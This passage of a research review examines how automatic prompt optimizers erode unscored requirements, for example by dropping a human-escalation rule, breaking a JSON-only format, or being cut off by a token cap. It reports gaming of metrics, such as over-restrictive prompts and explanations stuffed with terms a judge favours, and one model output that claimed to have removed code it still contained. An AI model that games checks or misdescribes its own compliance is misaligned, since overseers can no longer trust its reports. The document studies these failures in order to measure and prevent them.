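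The seed prompt for the question-answering tasks contained the rules on format, abstention and answer length mentioned earlier. For HotpotQA, it also contained the citation rule. The format rule required a single object in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and nothing else. Code checked every requirement, without human or language-model grading.

The optimizers received only the exact match score, which is the share of answerable questions where the model's answer is the same as the reference answer. The scoring program used the first JSON object it found anywhere in the output, but the format check accepted only outputs that were valid JSON from beginning to end. An output with no readable object scored zero and counted as violating every content requirement that applied to it.

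Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests before the main runs, using a tagged version of their own code repository rather than an outside registry. They expected each optimizer to cause a net regression on at least one requirement, and new violations to exceed the noise between two runs of the seed prompt. They also expected a simple gate to prevent at least half of the new violations while lowering the target metric by no more than one point. A fourth, exploratory hypothesis was that regressions would be concentrated in prompts that had lost a requirement's key phrase.

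### The first results

By these definitions, all three optimizers broke unscored requirements. On HotpotQA, exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, while net regression in citations was 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. Abstention and answer length also got worse, and a prompt author who looked only at exact match would have missed all of these regressions.

The results differed on the other two tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35 percent to between 72 and 78 percent, while the model followed the abstention rule slightly more often and answer length barely changed. On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 90.8 percent, and no optimizer changed the average by more than a point. IFEval was also a weak test because the "unscored" quantities were compliance rates for nine groups of instructions that the target metric already covered.

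Missing text didn't explain the regressions. The requirement's key phrase remained in 61 of 63 cases, and 27 of those 61 still showed a regression.

### Where the citations went

Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, and they traced the pattern to the length of the outputs. The optimized prompts led the model to restate the question and work through the context before writing the JSON object. The experiment capped outputs at 200 tokens, so the model often reached the cap before it had written any answer.

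One cut-off output could therefore count as several violations. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were in cut-off outputs. When Han and Kim counted only items where both prompts had produced a readable object, citations were slightly better after optimization, and the other content rules changed by about a point at most.

They then ran the seed prompt and the nine optimized HotpotQA prompts again with a cap of 1,024 tokens and no other change:

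| Measure on HotpotQA | Cap in tokens | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Outputs with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations | 200 | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
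| Net regression in abstention | 200 | | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1,024 | | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression in answer length | 200 | | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

A negative number means fewer violations than under the seed prompt. With the larger cap, content no longer regressed, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact-match score of the three optimizers to the highest.

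This explanation was not preregistered, but it is unlikely to be a pattern that arose by chance. All 1,629 unreadable question-answering outputs in the study were exactly 200 tokens long, and the failures disappeared when only the cap changed.

The optimizers selected prompts that often produced no answer, even though the same cap applied during the search. One reason is that these prompts still scored higher overall. Another is that the training and validation sets contained only answerable questions. The published figures imply that GEPA's prompts hit the cap on more than half of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but only about one in seven of the answerable ones, presumably because the model searches longer when the evidence isn't there. The search therefore never encountered the questions on which the prompts failed most often in this way.

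With the larger cap, the model still abstained on 88 to 90 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 89 percent under the seed prompt. The search included no unanswerable questions, so an instruction like "Always give a definite answer" might have raised the score, as it did for the shop despite contradicting its "not covered" rule. Either no such instruction appeared or it had no noticeable effect. But each run tried at most ten distinct prompts, and a longer search would have had more chances to find such an instruction.

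### The format rule

The larger cap didn't fix the format. The optimized prompts still contained the instruction to output only JSON, but 38.9 percent of the outputs under GEPA's prompts began with reasoning. The figure was 62.2 percent for MIPROv2, 25.7 percent for TextGrad and 2.7 percent for the seed prompt.

Optimized prompts do "break an explicit output contract", as Han and Kim conclude, but the seed prompt broke it more often, usually with a code fence (the formatting marks mentioned earlier). On HotpotQA, 90.4 percent of the seed prompt's outputs failed the strict check, compared with 36 to 81 percent under the optimized prompts with the original cap. By the strict count, optimization improved compliance with the format rule, but it also replaced a fault that software can easily remove with one that is harder to handle.

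How much this matters depends on the program that reads the output. A program that accepts only pure JSON would reject most answers under the seed prompt and fewer under the optimized ones. One that can only remove a code fence would handle most of the seed prompt's answers but fail on every answer with a preamble. One that searches for the first JSON object could read them all if the cap leaves enough room.

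Wahi reports a production failure of the first kind, in which an optimizer changed the requested output from a JSON object to a list. The model returned a list with correct findings, but the scoring script was written for an object and crashed. Depending on how the software handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or a good prompt scored zero. Wahi's system now checks that an edit leaves the declared output format unchanged. That check wouldn't have caught the preambles in Han and Kim's study, where the prompts still declared the right format but the model didn't follow it.

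The preambles also made responses longer. The 90th percentile of output length was 85 tokens under the seed prompt and between 235 and 355 under the optimized ones. The extra length didn't violate the length rule, because the check counted only the words in the "answer" field. The shop's 60-word limit applies to the whole reply, so a preamble would break it. The near-zero regression in answer length therefore doesn't show that optimized prompts would meet a limit like the shop's.

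### What the gates did

Han and Kim also tried two gates, which they describe as reference conditions rather than proposed methods. The selection gate took up to three top candidates from each finished run and tested them on the validation items plus 50 unanswerable questions. A candidate passed only if its net regression was zero or less on every unscored requirement.

On HotpotQA, all 21 optimized candidates failed, so the gate returned the seed prompt in all nine runs, losing the entire gain in exact match. These prompts did break requirements under the 200-token cap, but an author could not tell from a verdict of "failed on citations, abstention and length" that the remedy is a larger cap. On SQuAD 2.0, where no outputs were cut off, the gate still returned the seed prompt in four of nine runs, and average exact match was 50 to 61 percent instead of 72 to 78. A rule that allows no regression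 can reject a candidate over a single changed answer.

The in-loop gate is the all-or-nothing score described earlier, and it also reported each violation to the proposer. Under this gate, MIPROv2 kept the seed prompt, GEPA lost 6 points of exact match, and TextGrad lost 14. But the share of HotpotQA outputs with a strictly valid format rose from 19.2 to 73.7 percent with GEPA and from 63.6 to 78.4 percent with TextGrad.

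Neither gate met the preregistered standard. For GEPA and TextGrad, the in-loop gate reduced new violations by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the requirement, and most of these reductions fell short of the required 50 percent. One TextGrad run came closest, removing over 90 percent of new violations and gaining 1.7 points on the target metric. It failed because the confidence interval for that gain extended down to −1.3 points, just past the allowed loss of one point.

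With the 1,024-token cap, the gated prompts were still less accurate than the ungated ones. GEPA's prompts scored 54.9 percent with the gate and 62.2 percent without it, and TextGrad's scored 42.8 percent with it and 54.9 percent without it. The gated prompts also produced fewer preambles. This suggests that the JSON-only rule itself lowers accuracy on multi-step questions, because it leaves the model nowhere to work them out, though Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately. If so, an author may do better to change the rule than to enforce it, for example by adding a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field so that the model can work through the question inside a valid object.

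### Whether other models and tasks behave the same way

All of these results come from one task model, and a planned replication with an open-weight model didn't take place. There is evidence that the change in format can go the other way. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) ran GEPA on math problems with a DeepSeek reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to give only the boxed final answer. Exact match rose from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, and the average output shrank from 1,104 tokens to 727.

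A model that has already done its reasoning gains little from a preamble, so the search had no incentive to add one. But someone who wanted an explanation with each answer would have lost it, and exact match wouldn't have shown the loss. (This, too, was a single optimization run.)

Unscored rules can also become stricter. *Masked Erosion* (2026) used GEPA to optimize instructions for an agent in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The score measured only task success, and nothing checked the safety rules. A language-model judge flagged 13 rewrites for removing a rule about verifying passwords and other credentials. When the researchers read them, they found that the old rule let the agent use a noted credential only if it matched its own, while the new rule allowed only credentials supplied by the supervisor, which is stricter. All three flagged rewrites that GEPA kept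 were of this kind, so counting flags alone would have wrongly suggested that the safeguard had weakened.

Another limit of Han and Kim's study is its small number of runs. Its intervals come from resampling each optimizer's three HotpotQA runs. Each resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7 percent) of drawing the lowest run all three times. That is more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval leaves out at each end, so the lower end is just the lowest run, and the upper end is the highest run for the same reason. The interval for TextGrad's citation regression, 1.6 to 15.6 points, is therefore probably just the range of its three results. Han and Kim call such intervals unreliable.

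### Prompts that demand more than the criteria

Singhal and colleagues looked for a different problem, "prompt hacking", in which a prompt restricts the output more than the scoring criteria require, to make a pass more likely. For example, in the task with a minimum of 50 sentences, TextGrad changed the wording to "exactly 65" according to their paper, or "at least 65" according to Distyl's shorter account. An exact number rules out outputs of 52 or 80 sentences, even if the user would have been happy with them.

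They measured this on the same 148 writing tasks as before, which come from IFEval and which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-4.1 compared each prompt with the criteria three times, and the majority verdict counted:

| Prompts | Share flagged for gaming the criteria |
|---|---|
| Original, before optimization | 12.8% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% |

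Under the judge's instructions, only restrictions on structure and format can count as hacking, not restrictions on content. Capping a text at 150 words is hacking when the criterion allows up to 199. Banning a list of words that contain the letter "c" is acceptable if the criteria already forbid that letter.

Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human ones. The judge was fairly consistent, with all three votes agreeing for 83 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 91 percent of PrefPO's, but it could be consistently wrong. Singhal and colleagues list the lack of a human check as a limitation and recommend paying more attention to the differences between the rates than to the rates themselves. If the judge wrongly flags 12.8 percent of clean prompts and never misses a real case, the true rates would be about 84 percent for TextGrad and 28 percent for PrefPO.

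This correction may still understate the judge's false positives, because the judge checked each prompt line by line and TextGrad's very long prompts gave it many more chances to make one. But the gap between the two optimizers is so large that some of it is probably real.

The judge compared each prompt with the scoring criteria, not with the original prompt. One original prompt it flagged asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added "Make sure the response is in English". The writer presumably wanted English, but the criteria didn't mention language, so the judge counted the sentence as an unnecessary restriction. The judge can therefore treat an unscored requirement as hacking, and a prompt would be more likely to pass if an optimizer deleted every requirement that the criteria left out.

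The two studies are therefore compatible. Han and Kim counted outputs that no longer met unscored requirements and found few once the cap was large enough. Singhal and colleagues counted prompts with added restrictions and found many, at least from TextGrad. An optimizer could produce both results by keeping the author's rules and adding a dozen of its own. Singhal and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the writing before and after optimization, so their study doesn't show how much the added rules harm the outputs.

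### A higher score with no better work

Wahi describes a production system that reviewed contracts. The model had to decide whether a clause violated a policy, quote the relevant text and explain its reasoning. A language-model judge passed the explanation if it matched a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations with certain standard terms, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every explanation open with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model's precision in finding defects (the share of its reported defects that are real) didn't change.

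The case shows that a prompt optimizer can find and exploit a judge's weakness without being told about it. It doesn't show that the optimizer broke a requirement, since the model's work was apparently as good as before, though the explanations presumably became more tiresome to read. Some of the increase in the pass rate may have been deserved, since the old rate may have been too low. In another example Wahi gives, the judge failed a sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase.

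The size of the jump is also uncertain. Wahi's suites with this kind of check had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1 percent can only be 3 of 13, and no whole number of cases out of 13 gives 80.0 percent. If these are pass rates from single runs on one suite, as elsewhere in the paper, the two figures must cover different numbers of cases, for example 3 of 13 and 12 of 15. That would still be a large increase compared with the effect of rerunning an unchanged suite, which typically moved the result by at most one case. But a reader can't tell whether the judge marked the same contracts both times.

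In a later paper, Wahi calls the case evidence of exploitation, not a controlled estimate of how task quality changes as optimization continues. The incident in which a wrong label led the optimizer to delete valid tax rules is a clearer example of lost capability, but there the metric penalized the right behavior, which is a different problem from not scoring it. Both cases come from internal systems that outsiders can't examine, and Wahi warns against estimating how common such failures are from the ones people happened to notice.

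### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would start from a seed prompt that already meets its requirements, because a prompt that fails the format check on 90 percent of outputs can hardly get worse on that check. It would use several task models, including reasoning models, and search budgets closer to those in the optimizers' original papers. It would also set a high limit on output length and record why each output ended.

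The requirements should include some that raise the score when the model follows them, some that don't affect it, and some that lower it. If selection pressure causes the damage, those that lower the score should be broken most often, and more so as the search gets longer. If the proposer just makes copying mistakes, all three kinds should be broken about equally often. A control could further separate these causes by having the proposer rewrite the prompt the same number of times but keeping versions at random instead of by score.

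Another condition should add the requirements to the target metric. Dong and colleagues found that optimizers often failed to stay within limits even when they received the measurements, so not every violation happens because the metric omits a requirement. People should also compare the quality of the outputs without knowing which prompt produced each one, to cover the damage that Singhal and colleagues describe.

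Such a study would need many more runs, while more test questions would hardly help. All the answers in a run depend on the same optimized prompt, so they tend to go wrong together. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n answers from one run carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 450 questions and a correlation of 0.05, that is only 19, and even an unlimited number of questions would be worth no more than 20. Han and Kim calculate that, at this correlation, their study could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting a 5-point regression would take about nine times as many, or 27 per optimizer on each task instead of three. That is affordable. The whole study cost 88 dollars in model calls, so even nine times as many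 runs would cost about 800 dollars, though larger search budgets and more expensive models would add to that.

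## Whether preserved wording preserves behavior

Freezing an instruction's text protects a requirement only if the model keeps following the instruction as long as its wording stays in the prompt. Distance limits similarly assume that small changes in wording cause small changes in behavior. Han and Kim's results cast doubt on the first assumption, since many outputs broke the JSON-only rule while the prompts still contained it. Acharya and colleagues tested that assumption more directly, using a rule that the optimizer had an incentive to weaken.

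### A rule that costs points

The task model, Gemma 3 27B, had to classify the sentiment of movie-review snippets from SST-5. Acharya and colleagues added a seven-clause "contract" to the seed prompt. It contained a tool definition, safety instructions, a strict JSON format and a business rule called POLICY-1. Under this rule, if a snippet mentions "film" or "movie", the model must output "ESCALATE" instead of classifying it, so that a person can review it. About 26 percent of the snippets trigger the rule.

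The target metric counted only correct sentiment labels, so an escalation always scored zero. A second metric, not available to the optimizer, gave a point for escalating when the rule applied and for a correct label when it didn't. An otherwise perfect classifier would score 74 on the target metric and 100 on the second if it followed the rule, or 100 on the target metric and about 74 on the second if it ignored the rule. Escalating every snippet would score only about 26 on the second metric.

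Acharya and colleagues chose POLICY-1 carefully. Several ordinary safety clauses raised accuracy when the model obeyed them, so an optimizer could not improve accuracy by removing them. Another candidate, a rule to abstain when uncertain, had no measurable effect on the model even before optimization. POLICY-1 is easy to obey because it depends on a single word. Under the seed prompt, the model escalated 96.5 percent of the test snippets that triggered it.

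They then ran SPLICE, their block-based optimizer, three times in each of four versions that differed only in how they protected the contract. The search selected prompts by their score on 300 validation snippets. They ran each returned prompt once on 2,210 test snippets.

| Treatment of the contract | Candidates with the rule word for word | Target metric (validation) | Metric that credits escalation (test) | Rule obeyed (test) |
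|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 456 of 456 | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.8% |
| Editable, in separate blocks | 6 of 336 | 59.8 | 41.4 | 0% |
| Editable, whole prompt as one text | 44 of 372 | 59.4 | 41.6 | 0.1% |
| Editable, with a "do not edit" instruction | 111 of 408 | 58.9 | 40.2 | 1.4% |

The editable versions scored about 10 points higher than the frozen one on the metric available to the optimizer, and about 17 points lower on the metric that credited escalation. Nearly all of the difference came from escalations. The editable versions were no better at the task itself: on snippets that didn't trigger the rule, the frozen version labeled about 55.5 percent correctly and the version with editable blocks about 56.2 percent.

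With editable blocks, the proposer deleted the rule in 223 of 336 candidates, and all three returned prompts lacked it. When the whole prompt was one text, it instead reworded the rule in 316 of 372 candidates. The "do not edit" instruction prevented every deletion but hardly helped compliance. Compliance was low in these last two versions, and either the rewording or the surrounding text could have made the rule ineffective. The cause is unclear because the counts cover every candidate, while the compliance figures come from three returned prompts per version, and Acharya and colleagues don't give the rule's wording in those prompts.

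### Why the model obeyed a frozen rule less often

In the frozen version, the rule stayed identical in every candidate, but compliance fell from 96.5 to 66.8 percent. The rough 95 percent interval for the lower figure, based on three runs, is 51 to 82 percent, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop. The seed and the optimized prompts differed only in their other blocks.

The search rewarded text that weakened the rule. If the model labels about 55 percent of snippets correctly when it doesn't escalate, the fall in compliance added about 4 points to the target metric (26 percent of snippets × 29.7 percent fewer escalations × 55 percent). The optimizer couldn't change the rule, but it could still raise the score by adding text elsewhere that led the model to classify the snippet instead of escalating it.

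Acharya and colleagues conclude that the optimized blocks partly overrode the frozen one, but they didn't identify which edits were responsible. An open block might have told the model to always choose one of the five sentiment labels. The worked examples might also have conflicted with the rule. The snippets come from movie reviews, so an example could easily pair a snippet containing the word "film" with an ordinary sentiment label, and a model may follow the example instead of the rule. Or the open blocks may have grown so long that a short rule received less attention, as Darshan and Divekar suspected in their combined prompts.

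The seed prompt may have been better than all four optimized versions. Acharya and colleagues don't report its score on the metric that credits escalation, but its escalations alone would earn it about 25 points. It would beat the frozen version's 58.5 if it labeled more than 45 percent of the remaining snippets correctly. In a related experiment on the same task and model, the seed prompt labeled 56.2 percent of test snippets correctly. Optimization raised the validation score by 5.9 points but the test score by only 0.1. If the contract experiment went the same way, the optimizer weakened the rule with almost no gain in test accuracy.

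The researchers deliberately made this test hard by picking a rule that the model could score higher by breaking, since about a quarter of the examples penalized obeying it. They used an invented contract so that a simple program could detect every change to it exactly. Most requirements probably conflict with the metric much less. In Han and Kim's search, for example, prompts earned no points for breaking the abstention rule, and the model kept following it once the output cap was large enough.

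If the shop's staff had sometimes guessed when the policy gave no answer, the shop's data would resemble the data from Acharya and colleagues. The metric would then mark a correct "not covered" reply as wrong and reward the assistant for guessing.

The experiment also used only one task and one task model. A more capable model might follow a frozen rule more reliably, but it might also follow a conflicting instruction in the next block more reliably, so it isn't obvious which way the result would change.

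### Measuring what a clause contributes

A compliance rate doesn't reveal whether the clause is responsible for the behavior, because the model might behave the same way without it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measures the two things separately. For a clause C in a prompt S,

$$A_C = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S) \qquad B_C = A_C - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S \ominus C)$$

A is adherence, the probability that an output passes a program's check for the clause. B is the clause's effect. To calculate it, Zhu replaces the clause with neutral text of the same length in the same position, written S ⊖ C, and subtracts the new pass rate from the old one. Because the prompt's length and layout stay the same, the difference should come from the clause's content. Deleting the clause can give a different answer. When Zhu compared the two methods on ten clauses, they agreed on six, which was no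 better than chance, though ten clauses is a very small sample.

The two measurements sort clauses into five states:

| Adherence | Effect | State | Zhu's suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | Adopted | Leave it alone |
| High | About zero | Redundant | Leave it alone |
| Low | Positive | Underpowered | Add an example, or supply the start of the response |
| Low | About zero | Inert | Repeat it at the end of the prompt, or reword it as a command |
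| Any | Negative | Adverse | Undo the last rewrite |

Zhu's program treats adherence above 0.8 as high and an effect between −0.2 and 0.2 as zero. It collects outputs in pairs, one generated with the clause and one without. It stops when it reaches 80 percent confidence in both measurements, or after 30 pairs. If it hasn't reached that confidence by then, it labels the clause undecided.

The method can detect large effects but not small ones. As a check, Zhu measured the effects of 60 irrelevant administrative sentences, using ten pairs for each. The true effects were presumably zero, but chance sometimes produced measured effects of 0.2 or more. A fall in the shop's citation rate from 85 to 76 percent would be too small to measure reliably this way.

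Zhu's main experiments test whether a model keeps following a requirement after the user cancels it, the opposite of a frozen rule losing its effect. Each conversation asks for a Python function, adds requests for extra helper functions, and then cancels one of those requests. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still wrote the canceled function in 1.1 percent of cases with two extra requests, 23.8 percent with five, and 40.3 percent with eight. Two stronger models never did so in about 600 outputs each.

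One output still included the canceled function, with the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". A model's description of the rules it is following is therefore poor evidence that it follows them.

In another experiment, adding a one-sentence note that the request no longer applied reduced the rate from 13.5 to 8.7 percent. An irrelevant note of similar length didn't help. Rewriting the whole conversation as a list of current requirements eliminated the problem, but raised the share of outputs that were unreadable as code from 0.2 to 6 percent. Zhu's measurements could also be used to predict the problem. When the model would later write the canceled function in only one of two conversations, ranking them by these measurements put that conversation as the riskier one about 90 percent of the time.

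These results don't show that current rules weaken as a prompt grows. In the unmodified conversations, the small model followed the requirements still in force 98.3 percent of the time on average, although the extra functions were easy to write. The study used only Python tasks and Chinese-language conversations. Its measurement method is more relevant here than its findings, because the method works on any clause a program can check.

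### Auditing a frozen rule

The shop's author could use this method to find out whether her frozen "not covered" rule still works. She collects 100 questions that the policy doesn't address and runs them under the seed prompt and the optimized prompt. Then she replaces the rule in both prompts with a neutral sentence of ten words, such as "The shop first opened in 1998 and has two floors", and runs the questions again. Suppose she gets these results:

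| Prompt | "Not covered" replies with the rule | With neutral text instead | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Optimized | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Optimized, without "Always give a definite answer" | 86% | 8% | 78 points |

The rule is adopted in the seed prompt but underpowered in the optimized one. In the last row, the author also replaces "Always give a definite answer" with neutral text, and the rule regains nearly all of its effect. That sentence was weakening the rule, so she should remove it instead of strengthening the rule. Acharya and colleagues could have used the same kind of test to find the edits that weakened POLICY-1.

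If the optimized prompt had also produced 30 percent "not covered" replies without the rule, the rule would have no effect. Zhu suggests a different repair for that case, but there is little evidence that matching the repair to the problem helps. In a test where the model could retry after a failed check, choosing a repair by the type of failure gave a final pass rate of 89.3 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for plain retries.

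In Zhu's terms, POLICY-1 was probably underpowered after optimization. The model was unlikely to output "ESCALATE" without the rule, and never did so correctly under prompts that had lost the rule, so the frozen rule still raised compliance by about 67 points.

Testing one clause at a time can mislead an author who repeats important rules. The "not covered" rule and "Never guess" could each look redundant because the other still produces the same behavior, so she should also test replacing both together before deleting either.

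A redundant rule may also become necessary later, if the shop switches to a task model that doesn't behave that way by default.

### How much a small edit can change

The best-known evidence on small edits is about formatting. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), an early study by Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

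These are extreme values, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical edit. Suppose equivalent formats give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between the best and worst of ten formats would then average about 9 points, and the gap among a hundred would average about 15, even though most pairs would differ by only a few points. But an optimizer tries many versions and keeps the best, so it can gain several points from formatting alone.

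Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring, which often rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. They conclude that modern models are more robust than people had believed. But if the shop's software needs an exact label, a correct answer worded differently still fails.

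Models still seem to have trouble following precise instructions. Rigid answer matching is a less likely explanation for failures on checkable tasks like those in IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on groups of "cousin prompts", which are requests that differ slightly from one another. The models often followed the instructions in one version but not in another.

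The effect of a small edit also depends on the task model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found less sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned on example responses, and when the prompt included worked examples. Small edits therefore call for more caution when an assistant runs on a small model.

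A model can also fail to respond to a small edit that changes the meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming tasks. When changing a single word or unit reversed or altered the task, fewer than half of the models adapted. Hiding a descriptive function name lowered the pass rate by up to 20 points. The models seem to have recognized familiar tasks from the name and relied less on the details. If a prompt resembles a common task, the wording of a rule may matter less than its author expects, whether or not that wording is frozen.

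*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), which compared seven kinds of small modification on 11 models, gives some support for distance limits. Changing more words was more likely to cause sensitivity than changing fewer. The effect also depended on where the change was, which a count of changed words would not measure. In two families of models, the smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt and the larger ones to changes in the first half.

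### A length limit in Claude Code

Developers seldom publish detailed accounts of prompt changes that went wrong, but Anthropic did in April 2026 with *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On April 16, the company had added two sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, of its coding agent, Claude Code. The new sentences limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

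Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. But users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since March, and Anthropic was investigating several possible causes. As part of the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered performance by 3 percent with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the change on April 20.

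Three percent on one evaluation is a small effect, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. The user complaints add little evidence about this change, because two earlier changes had also lowered quality and Opus 4.7 launched on the same day as the new limits. Because people wrote the edit, the case doesn't show what an optimizer would do.

The length limits show that a sentence in a prompt can affect more than the behavior it describes, because they also hurt coding. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as wordy and says this makes the model better at hard problems, so the limits may have left it less room to reason through them. Han and Kim's JSON-only rule may have lowered accuracy for the same reason. Zhu's measure checks a clause only against its own requirement, so if Claude's messages did become shorter, the length limits would be rated as adopted and the score would not reflect the harm to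 coding.

Anthropic also writes that the limits caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Like that of POLICY-1, their effect depended on the surrounding text, so testing the same line in an older prompt might not have revealed the problem. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, do further line-by-line tests, and make releases more gradual.

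The edit was also tiny by the usual measures. The two sentences have 22 words, so adding them to a 2,000-word prompt would give a normalized edit distance of about 0.01, which almost any limit would allow.

### Combining protection of the text with tests of its effect

Freezing still helped in Acharya and colleagues' experiment, where compliance was about two-thirds with freezing and almost zero in the editable versions. But an author who freezes a rule should compare its compliance rate with the rate under the seed prompt, because 66.8 percent looks like a success when compared only with the editable versions. She could also freeze the worked examples, or at least check that none of them breaks a frozen rule.

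A distance limit on the open blocks might have prevented some of the loss, because the harmful edits must have been in those blocks. Acharya and colleagues didn't try this combination. The limit probably wouldn't stop a five-word contradiction, but it might prevent a long set of examples from overwhelming a short rule.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers could choose several rules that the model follows almost every time under the seed prompt. They would freeze those rules and optimize the open blocks under three metrics, one that penalizes compliance, one that ignores it and one that rewards it. If compliance fell only under the first metric, selection for higher scores would be the likely cause. To test the effect of length, they could pad the seed's open blocks with neutral text to the length of the optimized ones. They could then restore the optimized blocks to their seed wording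 one at a time to find which block reduced compliance.

Acharya and colleagues' compliance rates had a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, so about seven runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference. The researchers should repeat the search with several distance limits on the open blocks. If compliance fell steadily as the prompts moved further from the seed, a prompt author could choose a limit that kept it high enough. If prompts at the same distance differed widely in compliance, the author would have to measure compliance directly.
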